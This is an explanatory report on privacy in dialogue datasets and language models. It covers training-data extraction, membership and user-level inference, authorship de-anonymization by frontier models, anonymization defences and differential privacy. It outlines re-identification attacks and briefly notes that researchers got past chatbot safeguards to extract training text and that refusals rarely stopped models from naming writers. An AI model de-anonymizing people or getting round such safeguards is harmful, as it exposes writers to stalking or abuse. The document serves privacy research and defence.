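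About 300 people prepared to sue Scatter Lab in early 2021, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the plaintiffs' favour. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was scientific research and so didn't require consent. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July.

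### When a model repeats its training data

A chatbot that composes its own replies does so using its **weights**, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than selecting messages from a database. During training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it, and each mistake shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Most of these shifts combine into general patterns, such as grammar or the usual reply to a greeting. **Memorization** occurs when the weights store specific content from the training data, such as one person's phone number.

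**Extraction** means getting a model to output text it memorized from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. By this measure, models memorize some of their training data, but far from all of it.

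An attacker looking for unknown details can't prompt the model with the first half of a passage. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues instead had GPT-2, an early language model, generate text. They then used the probabilities it assigned to pick out passages it had probably copied from its training data, according to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks of this kind recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive. Researchers later got around the safeguards of commercial chatbots and extracted training text from them too.

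Larger models memorize more because they have more capacity to store details. Repetition also increases memorization, since each copy of a passage shifts the weights in the same direction. In PersonalDialog, a post with 50 branches of comments could appear in 50 sessions, and a model would train on it 50 times unless the developer removed the duplicates. Most of the replies would appear once. A model is therefore most likely to memorize the words of people whose posts drew many replies or who wrote the same thing repeatedly.

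A single test can miss memorized text because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a passage appears in one answer out of 1,000, someone who asks 5,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Some researchers therefore measure how many attempts an attacker would need to extract a passage.

A test for memorization can also give a false positive. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that producing a training text is not enough to show that a model memorized it, and compares how readily a model generates training texts with how readily it generates similar texts from outside the training data. In one comparison, Llama 2 13B generated both equally readily, so that test couldn't show whether the model had memorized any of the training texts.

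A model can produce correct personal details that it never saw in training. If everyone at a company has an email address of the form firstname.lastname, for example, a model can work out an employee's address from their name. This may be as unwelcome to the employee as the release of a memorized address, but removing the address from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

### Finding out whether someone was in the data

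In **membership inference**, an attacker tries to learn only whether a model was trained on a certain text. This can harm people when being in the dataset reveals something private about them, for example if a company trained a chatbot on messages from a support group for people with a rare disease.

Attacks that test whether a text was in the training data rely mainly on the probability the model gives to that text. But a model gives a high probability to any ordinary sentence, so a good attack has to allow for how predictable the text is. LiRA, one of the strongest methods, does this by training many other models for comparison, which takes a lot of computation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports tests of LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC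 stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Those models were small by current standards, and Kandpal and colleagues note that membership inference works better as models grow. A low score on a small model is therefore weak evidence that a large model would also score low.

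**User-level inference** asks whether any of a person's writing was in the training data. The attacker doesn't need the texts that the developer used, only some other writing by the same person. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on models that had already learned general language and then received further training, called fine-tuning, on text from a particular group of people. For each of the *m* texts the attacker has, the attack compares the probability *p* from the fine-tuned model with the probability *p*₀ from the model before fine-tuning, and averages the results:

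*T* = (1/*m*) × Σ log(*p*(*xᵢ*) / *p*₀(*xᵢ*))

*T* will be high if fine-tuning has raised the probabilities the model assigns to text in the person's style and on their subjects. The attacker concludes that the person was in the data if *T* exceeds a chosen threshold. The attack requires access to these probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

| Fine-tuning data | Number of writers | Median texts per writer | AUC |
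|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 5,194 users | 144 | 0.56 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 87 | 0.66 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 136 senders | 279 | 0.88 |

The attack worked best on the emails because there were few senders, each contributed a large share of the data, and emails contain names and signatures. It barely worked on Reddit, but when the researchers added the same ten-token phrase to all of a user's comments, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A person who always signs off the same way is therefore easier to detect.

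Even the result for emails would not justify much confidence about whether any one person was in the data. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of people outside the data, the attack found only 4.4% of those in it. With a threshold that falsely flagged 5%, it found 28%.

Model size made almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.66 for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.65 for one ten times larger. The amount of text per person mattered much more. In a test with altered news data, the AUC was 0.77 when each writer had contributed 100 articles, but close to chance when each had contributed five. Most speakers in PersonalDialog contributed only a few short utterances, so this attack would probably fail for them. It would be more likely to work on LiveChat, which has thousands of dialogues for each streamer.

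### Personas inside a model's vectors

Some models hold a more explicit record of their speakers. For example, the 2016 network by Li, Galley and colleagues stores a vector for each Twitter user. People who write alike have similar vectors, so an attacker who knew the ages of a few hundred users could train a classifier on their vectors and use it to estimate the ages of the rest.

The chatbot that Zheng and colleagues built from PersonalDialog carries much less of this risk, because everyone with the same trait value shares a vector. Developers can therefore give a chatbot a consistent persona without storing a profile of any individual.

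Models also create temporary vectors as they process a conversation. Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, tested whether these vectors reveal the speaker's persona. They fine-tuned a GPT-2-based chatbot on PersonaChat, the dataset of invented characters, then trained a small classifier to choose which of 4,332 persona sentences applied to the speaker, using only the chatbot's vector for each utterance. The classifier was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always choosing the most common sentence.

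Much of this information was stated openly in the text. In one example, a speaker mentions being a vegan, and the classifier picks "I am a vegan." The result matters mainly when someone can see the vectors but not the text. A company might delete its users' messages but keep the vectors for analysis, regarding them as anonymous even though they still reveal diets, hobbies and jobs.

As a defence, Li, Song and Fan also trained the chatbot alongside a simulated attacker, penalizing the chatbot whenever its vectors helped the attacker. This cut the real classifier's accuracy to 0.5% with almost no loss in the quality of replies. The defence protects people talking to the chatbot, but it doesn't remove anything the model memorized from its training data.

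### Naming the writer of a single text

The largest recent change is that a general-purpose model can name a writer from one new text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several models a text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. They had to list their evidence, weigh it, and give a name and a confidence level.

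One set of texts contained 15,136 peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews and their writers' names had never been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. One researcher, who had been the conference's program co-chair, ran these tests alone to keep the reviews confidential. Another set contained 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words, posted after 22 September 2026. The researchers excluded comments that contained the writer's username, linked to a personal page or promoted the writer's own work.

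| Model | Unpublished reviews: reviewer named | Reddit comments: username named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 5.3% |

Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified almost twice as many of the Reddit users. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers as candidates, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had chosen to stay off it.

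The models rely on both subject matter and style. For instance, Fable 5.2 named the writer of one signed journal review by combining the reviewer's description of their own field, an unusual position in a specialist debate, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. Each clue applies to many people, like the quasi-identifiers in a profile.

Topic alone explains only part of Opus 5.5's success at identifying authors. It named an author for 12% of 34 new research papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The full text adds detail about the work as well as style, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of content and style.

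### Who is recognizable

A model's success rate depends mostly on how much it has already learned about the writer. Desai and colleagues counted how many times each Reddit user posted or commented in the same forum, or subreddit, between June 2025 and May 2026.

| Earlier posts and comments in the subreddit | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
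| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

For users with no earlier activity in the subreddit, Opus 5.5 never found the username and Fable 5.2 found it once in 47 attempts. These users weren't necessarily new to Reddit, since some may have been active in other subreddits. Fable 5.2's success also varied by subject. It named the writers of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums because it helps their models write code.

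The models can also predict which people they will recognize. The researchers gave them only a name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. They then ran the Reddit test five times on Fable 5.2, which was right all five times for 93% of the comments by users it had rated 3 and 0.4% of those by users it had rated 0. For Opus 5.5, these ratings predicted success better than the number of posts did. Attackers can use such ratings to choose targets, and users can use them to estimate their own exposure.

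A low familiarity rating doesn't guarantee that an account is safe, because accuracy also depends on how long the model reasons. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as unfamiliar, accuracy rose from 0% at its lowest reasoning setting to 8% at its highest. For accounts it knew a little, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%.

The models have learned enough about some users to imitate their writing. Given only a username and a subreddit, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that person's style. The researchers then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. For 45% of the 166 users it had both learned a lot about and identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended person. Somebody could use this ability to impersonate a user, although the test doesn't show that the imitations would fool a human reader.

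### How much a correct username reveals

An attacker who has a username still has to link the account to a person. The comments in the test also appeared on Reddit beside their writers' usernames, so anyone could have found them by searching for the text.

The danger is greater when a search could not identify the person. For example, someone might write about an abusive partner from a new account, and a model might link that account to their main one. A model could also restore usernames that a dataset's builders had removed, even if the original posts were no longer online. But the test used ordinary comments, not ones from accounts that people had created to hide their identity.

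PersonalDialog's speakers would be much harder to recognize than these Reddit users. Their utterances average about nine words, and a typical speaker writes about 60 words in total, whereas every Reddit comment in the test had at least 200. All the models recognized authors more easily from longer texts. A model trained only on PersonalDialog could not learn anyone's Weibo username from the ID field, because Zheng and colleagues masked it. The risk comes from general-purpose models that may have been trained on the original pages, where the username appears next to the post.

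An attacker can make a model's identifications more reliable by discarding the uncertain ones. In a test on Reddit comments, stories, research papers and published reviews, Fable 5.2 named the right person 27% of the time. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Keeping only those answers would preserve about 80% of the correct identifications. The test included many people unfamiliar to the model, so the 87% figure is more realistic than one from a test where every target is easy to find.

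Weaker models pose a different danger because they can be overconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave an average confidence of 43% on the same texts but was right only 5% of the time, so someone who trusted its answers would usually blame the wrong person.

Refusals offered little protection. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for only 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when accessed through the programming interface that companies use to build products, compared with 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Having another model rewrite the comments helped somewhat, reducing Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit from 16.8% to 10.4%.

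### What deletion and unlearning can change

Scatter Lab promised that if users objected, it would delete their messages from Iruda's response database, which would stop the chatbot from sending them. But the deletion would not change the algorithms already trained on 9.4 billion messages.

Training turns a person's posts into small changes spread across a model's weights and mixed with the effects of everyone else's text. A chatbot without web access uses those weights to answer and doesn't look up the posts, so deleting a Reddit account doesn't change what the model has learned. Deletion can reduce what later models learn, but only if their developers collect the pages again instead of using an old copy.

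**Unlearning** means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this is too expensive to do for every removal request. A cheaper method is to continue training the existing model to make the unwanted text less probable. The developer can then test, for example, whether the model still completes a person's phone number. Even if the tested prompts no longer produce the number, a different prompt might.

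Recognition is harder to unlearn because it doesn't depend on one passage. The developer would have to find everything the person wrote, including posts that other people had quoted, and perhaps pages about the person. The person would also have to tell the developer which accounts were theirs, revealing the connection they wanted to hide.

It would also be difficult to check whether the model still held information about someone. In the Reddit tests, Fable 5.2 at its lowest reasoning setting seemed unable to identify most of the users it had only a little information about, but it named far more of them when it reasoned for longer. A developer who ran only the quick test could conclude that information was gone when it was just harder to retrieve. Training the model to refuse has a similar weakness, because the information remains in the model and another way of using it may still produce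 an answer.

Unlearning also doesn't change copies that have already been released, so anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version after the developer releases a corrected one.

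## Protections that go further than removing fields

A language model can often infer a trait from a person's posts even after the field for that trait has been emptied. Builders who want stronger protection can rewrite the posts, limit how much a model learns from any one person, or publish conversations between invented speakers.

### Rewriting until a model can't guess

A **text anonymizer** is a program that deletes or rewrites identifying details while trying to keep the text useful. Rule-based filters do this for names and numbers but miss indirect clues. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who had walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, so a filter has nothing to mask. But the shark appeared in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, and a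 model that has learned this can infer where the writer lived.

Adversarial anonymization uses one model as an attacker and another as an editor. The attacker reads the text, tries to infer traits such as age, sex and location, and explains its reasoning. The editor uses that explanation to rewrite the passages that revealed those traits. The attacker then tries again on the new version alone. This continues until the attacker can't infer anything more or a set number of rounds has passed.

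The researchers tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 making the final attack. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the traits from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool masked them. After five rounds of rewriting, it got 41.6% right. An editor that worked without the attacker's explanations did worse after five rounds than the full method did after two.

Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. In one case, GPT-4 guessed that the writer of a comment about lipstick was a woman even after the editor had removed every mention of the writer's sex. Rewriting can't prevent such guesses without changing what the comment is about. The method hid precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city for 1.3% of the city labels and the right country for 46.1% of the country labels. This helps against re-identification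 because far more people share a country than a city.

Fifty people judged a sample and found the rewritten texts much more readable than the masked ones. But the rewritten texts lost some meaning with each round. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per comment with GPT-4. At that price, one round on all of PersonalDialog's utterances would cost up to about $2 million, although open models can do the work for less.

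### Planting false clues

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop but instructs the editor to mislead the attacker. To hide that a writer is 30, for instance, the editor might add hints that the writer is 45. The loop stops once the attacker guesses wrong, which took an average of 1.3 rounds.

In a test on 525 artificial conversations, the method reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while the researchers' own version of adversarial anonymization reduced it to 43.2%. The 7.2% result probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The same small model, Phi-3-small, edited the texts, checked them and appears to have made the final attack, so the editing stopped exactly when that attacker failed. With other models as editors, the attacker was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time, which is still a large improvement.

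The false clues also make the text less faithful to the original. When a model scored rewrites of 196 real Reddit posts for faithfulness, IncogniText got 87.5 out of 100 and adversarial anonymization got 98.0.

Both methods are poorly suited to dialogue data labelled with speakers' traits. If the trait fields keep their true values, an attacker can read them however well the editor has disguised the text. If the builder changes the fields to match the false clues, a chatbot trained on the data learns from a language model's imitation of how a 45-year-old would write. A builder who needs the traits would do better to have the editor remove the other details that identify a speaker, such as schools, employers and unusual events.

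### Attackers who can search the web

The attackers in those tests had only the text. Someone with a search agent can look up an unusual project or career and find the person's name, even if the text no longer reveals their age or income.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, an anonymizer that first uses a model with web search to find facts that could identify the particular speaker. It adds these facts to a standard list of eight traits, runs the adversarial loop, and compares the result with the original. AURA treats every passage that the editor changed as risky and replaces it with a blank.

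Another model fills in the blanks and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged. For example, it might replace "the only beekeeping club in the county" with "a local hobby club". It produces several versions, and separate checks score each one for leaked traits, overly specific details and lost content. AURA rejects the versions that are too specific and, of those left, picks the one that leaks least.

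The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the interviews Anthropic had published. An earlier attack had linked each interview to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. The researchers then had three models with web search try to name the speakers from the rewritten transcripts. They measured usefulness by how many connections another model could still recover between a fact about the speaker and something the speaker had said.

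| Protection | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard traits only | 8 to 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with details specific to the speaker | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

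The ranges cover the three attackers and, in the last row, three versions of AURA. When AURA used only the eight standard traits, it protected people about as well as adversarial anonymization, so its privacy advantage came from finding the details that could identify each speaker. Filling in blanks instead of rewriting the whole text mainly preserved more of the content, though the size of that gain is uncertain with only 53 interviews.

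Li and colleagues point out that AURA offers no formal guarantee and that a stronger attacker might find clues these three missed. AURA is also expensive at scale because the builder has to investigate every speaker, which could cost as much as trying to identify them all.

Wen and Li tested simpler defences on 143 of the artificial interviews in AgentDoxx, choosing only those that at least one of 12 attackers had traced to the right person. Without any defence, the attackers traced an average of 75.1% of these interviews correctly. Masking with Presidio reduced this to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 45.9%.

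The defence most like IncogniText replaced true details with plausible false ones. It changed less than 1% of the characters and reduced the average to 34.2%, but at least one attacker still identified the speaker in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models labelled the contradictions transcription errors and chose the candidate who matched everything else. Wen and Li also warn that a defence that points attackers to the wrong person shifts the harm to that person.

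They got a similar result, 35.1%, by removing the passages that attackers rely on, which made up 2.64% of the text. They trained a small model to find these passages, using records of earlier attacks that included the search queries and, for some models, the reasoning.

Telling the attacking models to respect privacy reduced the average share of speakers they named to 21.6%, but this doesn't protect a dataset builder, because an attacker can leave the instruction out. Two models stopped naming anyone, while another still named 58.0% of the speakers. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results.

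### Attackers who have a person's other writing

Some services pass a user's messages to an AI company without revealing who sent them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could still link these messages to the user's earlier conversations under a known account. The paper's benchmark, PromptAnonBench, contains conversations from WildChat and SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' exchanges with coding agents.

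For each anonymous conversation, the attack finds the most similar earlier one with a known author. The researchers set the threshold so that the attack falsely recognized no more than 10% of users who had no earlier conversations. At that threshold, it linked at least one conversation to the right account for 50% to 75% of the programmers and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. The figure for programmers is imprecise because it comes from only about 30 people.

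Rewriting had a negligible effect on these rates. One defence, StyleRemix, rewrote every message in a formal style. Another replaced names with placeholders and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Both left the subject of the conversation largely unchanged, so a programmer who kept working on the same problem could remain recognizable. Adding text designed to confuse the matching program made it harder to group one person's conversations together but barely changed how many people the attack recognized.

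Defences also look weak because a user counts as exposed if even one conversation is linked. Suppose a defence halves the chance of linking each conversation, from 10% to 5%. For a user with 20 conversations, if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one link falls only from 88% to 64%.

Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text made it harder for a model to name the writer from memory, but the effect depended on the kind of text. For confidential peer reviews contributed by volunteers, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, because a paraphrase has to keep the content, which helps identify the authors.

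### Why the results differ

The results look contradictory mainly because the attackers knew different things and wanted different things.

| Defence | What the attacker had | What the attacker wanted | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial anonymization | A person's comments | A trait | 86.7% | 41.6% |
| IncogniText | One text | A trait | 71.2% | 7.2% |
| AURA | An interview and web search | A name | All 53, by selection | 0 to 7 of 53 |
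| False details | An interview and web search | A name | 75.1% | 34.2% |
| Restyling and scrubbing | Earlier conversations from known accounts | A link to an account | 50% to 75% of programmers | About the same |

An editor hiding a trait has one fact to disguise and can check whether it succeeded. To stop a search agent, it has to find every combination of details that leads to a public page about the person. AURA looked for these combinations before editing, which probably explains much of its better result. The interviews in AgentDoxx were also harder to protect because a model had written them from facts on the speakers' own web pages. An attacker with a person's earlier writing can identify them if their old and new conversations are similar enough, even without a distinctive fact. Pham and colleagues didn't test adversarial anonymization, IncogniText or AURA, so those methods may do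 better than the rewriting they tried.

The attacker is in an even stronger position with PersonalDialog, because the original posts may still be on Weibo. Rewriting every post would stop anyone from finding a speaker by searching for an exact sentence, but matching a rewritten post to its original is probably easier than matching two separate conversations. Rewriting is more useful for conversations that nobody has published elsewhere, such as interviews or private chats.

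### How differential privacy works

None of these anonymizers can promise that a better attacker will fail. **Differential privacy** gives a promise of this kind, because it is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A randomized computation *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

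Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for any set of results *S* and any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that are the same except that one has an extra unit of data, such as one post. *S* could be, for example, all the trained models that complete a certain phone number.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so if a result has a 1 in 10,000 chance without your post, its chance with your post is at most about 2.7 in 10,000, plus δ. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, which on its own guarantees very little. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise.

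δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that researchers usually set δ well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people. They do so because a program that published one randomly chosen person's complete record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/*n*.

The usual way to train a language model with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each batch of text, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions. DP-SGD adds two steps:

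1. **Clipping.** The program calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a limit *C*. If *C* is 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.4 alone. A very unusual text therefore can't change the model much more than an ordinary one.
2. **Noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the number of examples in the batch. The noise hides whether any particular example was there.

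Each training step reveals a little more about the training data, so the program keeps a running total of the privacy loss. Large batches help because they spread the same amount of noise over more examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) states that the method's usefulness depends on very large batches, which take a lot of computing power.

### Why the protected unit matters

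The definition of differential privacy leaves open whether the unit of data is one post or everything a person wrote. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with ε = 0.5 per post, so that each post can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. For someone who wrote 20 posts, these factors multiply, so the guarantee for the whole person is ε = 20 × 0.5 = 10, which allows a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

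This is the pure guarantee, with δ = 0. A δ above zero grows too, by a factor of about 34,000 in this example. Researchers can calculate tighter limits for DP-SGD, but people who post more still get weaker protection.

An average speaker in PersonalDialog, with 6.6 utterances, would have a factor of about 28. The guarantee would be weakest for the most active people, who are also the easiest to recognize, and would be meaningless for someone with 500 posts.

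User-level privacy solves this by treating all of a person's text as one unit. A developer can cap the number of posts per person and add enough noise to cover them all. It can also sample people instead of posts for each batch, average the gradients from several of each person's posts, and clip that average. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that sampling people works better than sampling posts in nearly all the fine-tuning tests it covers, and recommends sampling people for developers with a lot of computing power.

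Even this guarantee covers only the text a developer counts as a person's own. Other people's replies can also reveal someone's traits, so full protection would require the developer to count every dialogue a person took part in, including what others wrote, as that person's data.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, is the largest model trained with differential privacy from the start that Google had released by October 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages, and the model reproduced none of them, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google had trained without differential privacy, reproduced some.

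The model is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On a trivia test, it answered 11.2% of questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. On a school science test, it scored 51.8%, compared with 71.3%. The two models also differ in design, so private training may not explain the whole gap. The team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

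VaultGemma's formal guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training data included some documents up to seven times. By the simple rule, a text that appeared in seven sequences would have ε = 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million. For someone whose text appeared that often, the test that found no memorized text is therefore better evidence of protection than the formal guarantee.

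Measurements of full user-level privacy come from smaller models. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on emails from about 18,000 senders at Enron, treating each sender as the unit of privacy. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Guarantee for each sender | Capping emails per sender | Sampling senders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | – |
| ε = 8 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
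| ε = 3 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| ε = 1 | 35.2 | 34.0 |

Even the weakest of these guarantees raised perplexity by almost half, and its formal value is also doubtful. Suppose the user-level inference attack by Kandpal and colleagues falsely flags 1% of people who weren't in the data. With ε = 1, it can find at most about 2.7% of those who were. With ε = 8, the guarantee would allow it to find nearly all of them, although a real attack would probably find far fewer.

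User-level privacy should reduce a model's performance less when the training data covers more people. Kandpal and colleagues note that the loss can be large when the data doesn't cover very many users, and that studies commonly use datasets of around 100,000 users. PersonalDialog has 8.47 million speakers, most of whom wrote little, so it would suit this kind of training better than most dialogue datasets.

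### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't protect data that the builder also publishes. Even if Zheng and colleagues had trained their chatbot with a perfect privacy guarantee, anyone could still have downloaded and searched the PersonalDialog files.

The guarantee also covers only the training done with differential privacy. A developer might use differential privacy to fine-tune a general-purpose model that had already been trained on the same speakers' Weibo pages without that protection. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

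A model trained with differential privacy can still infer people's traits. It can learn from thousands of people that mentioning a "hook turn" suggests someone lives in Melbourne, then apply this to a person whose posts were not in its training data. The privacy guarantee limits only what the model learns from any one person's data.

Some programs apply differential privacy to the text itself, which would protect a published dataset, but the results so far are poor. In the tests on the Anthropic interviews, DP-MLM replaced words at random, with a separate ε for each word. At ε = 10 per word, no attacker identified anyone, but none of the useful connections survived. At ε = 140, 59.3% of the connections survived and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 of the 53 speakers. AURA did better on both measures. The formal guarantee is weak even at the stricter setting, because a nine-word post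 at ε = 10 per word has a total ε of 90.

Frikha and colleagues got similar results with another program, DP-BART, which made texts almost meaningless at ε = 1,000 and left them almost unchanged at ε = 2,500.

### Inventing the speakers

A builder can avoid exposing real speakers by using invented characters, such as those crowd workers wrote for PersonaChat. This is expensive, and the workers may still borrow details from their own lives.

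Language models can now write both the characters and the conversations. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments by 300 artificial people in 103 discussion threads. As Du and colleagues describe, its builders first created profiles with eight traits, such as age, occupation and place of birth. They then gave each profile to a language model agent, and the agents commented on one another's posts. Finally, they used a language model to help label the comments with the traits a reader could infer, and people checked the labels.

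Human readers couldn't tell SynthPAI's artificial comments from real ones, and tests of attribute inference on them led to the same general conclusions as tests on real data. This makes SynthPAI useful for research that would otherwise expose people. Staab and colleagues, for example, refused to release their real Reddit comments but repeated their main tests on SynthPAI and other artificial texts so that others could check the results.

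SynthPAI is less suitable as a replacement for PersonalDialog because it is far smaller, and its users write fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. Real dialogue also includes people who don't fit stereotypes, whereas a model asked to write as a 60-year-old farmer may rely on them, and a chatbot trained on its output would learn them.

### When artificial text describes a real person

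Model-written text can still identify someone. The interviews in AgentDoxx are artificial, and people who tried to tell them from real ones were right only 49.3% of the time. But the interviews describe real individuals, and the best search agents traced nearly half of them to the right person, so Wen and Li don't release the transcripts.

Asking a model to turn each PersonalDialog record into a new conversation might not protect the person described, because their job, town and unusual hobby could remain even though the wording changes. Mixing details from several people would help, but it could also produce a profile that happens to fit somebody else.

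A generator may also draw on real people in its training data. It could repeat a memorized passage or imitate a writer it recognizes, as Opus 5.5 did when Desai and colleagues gave it Reddit usernames. Opus 5.5 was much less able to imitate unfamiliar users. Among 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor recognized from real comments, it never attributed an imitation to the intended user. The researchers requested each imitation by username, so the test doesn't show how often a model would copy a real person when asked to invent someone.

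### Publishing text from a private generator

Differential privacy can limit this copying. A builder would fine-tune a model on the real dialogues with user-level differential privacy, use it to generate new ones, and publish only those. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes the post-processing property that makes this possible. Further processing of a private computation's output doesn't weaken its privacy guarantee, provided the original data isn't used again. The builder can therefore generate any number of dialogues from the trained model without further loss of privacy.

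The model also needs to learn which traits go with which text. The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff study privately fine-tuned a model to write an article from its title, and a builder could similarly train one to write a dialogue from two sets of traits. To get a realistic mix of speakers, the builder would also need to know how many people have each combination of traits and add noise to those counts.

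The noise would distort the counts very little. Each speaker belongs to only one of the 2,870 combinations of gender, age and location in PersonalDialog, so adding or removing a speaker changes one count by one. At ε = 1, the standard method would change each count by about one on average, compared with an average count of 2,950. Text is much harder to protect because a model has to learn millions of parameters from it, and private training adds noise to every parameter it adjusts.

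The noise would mostly erase topics that only a few people write about, which protects those people but makes the artificial speakers more alike. The guarantee would also not cover anything the model learned before the private fine-tuning. Starting from VaultGemma would reduce that risk, but the generated text would be worse.

Before publication, a builder can search the original dataset for sentences that closely match the generated ones. This would catch copied passages but miss a real person described in new words. To look for such people, the builder could run a search agent on a sample of the artificial speakers and check whether it finds anyone who fits their descriptions. If the builder then deletes or rewrites dialogues because they match the original data, that choice reveals something about the data, and the formal guarantee no longer covers the published set.

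## Whether posting in public makes data free to use

Some people who collect social media data see little need to protect it, because its writers had already posted it in public. Zheng and colleagues did take precautions with PersonalDialog, but they also pointed out that all five of its traits were public. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person chose to publish the information.
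2. Anyone may read it.
3. Collecting what anyone may read adds no harm.
4. Therefore, collecting it needs no permission.

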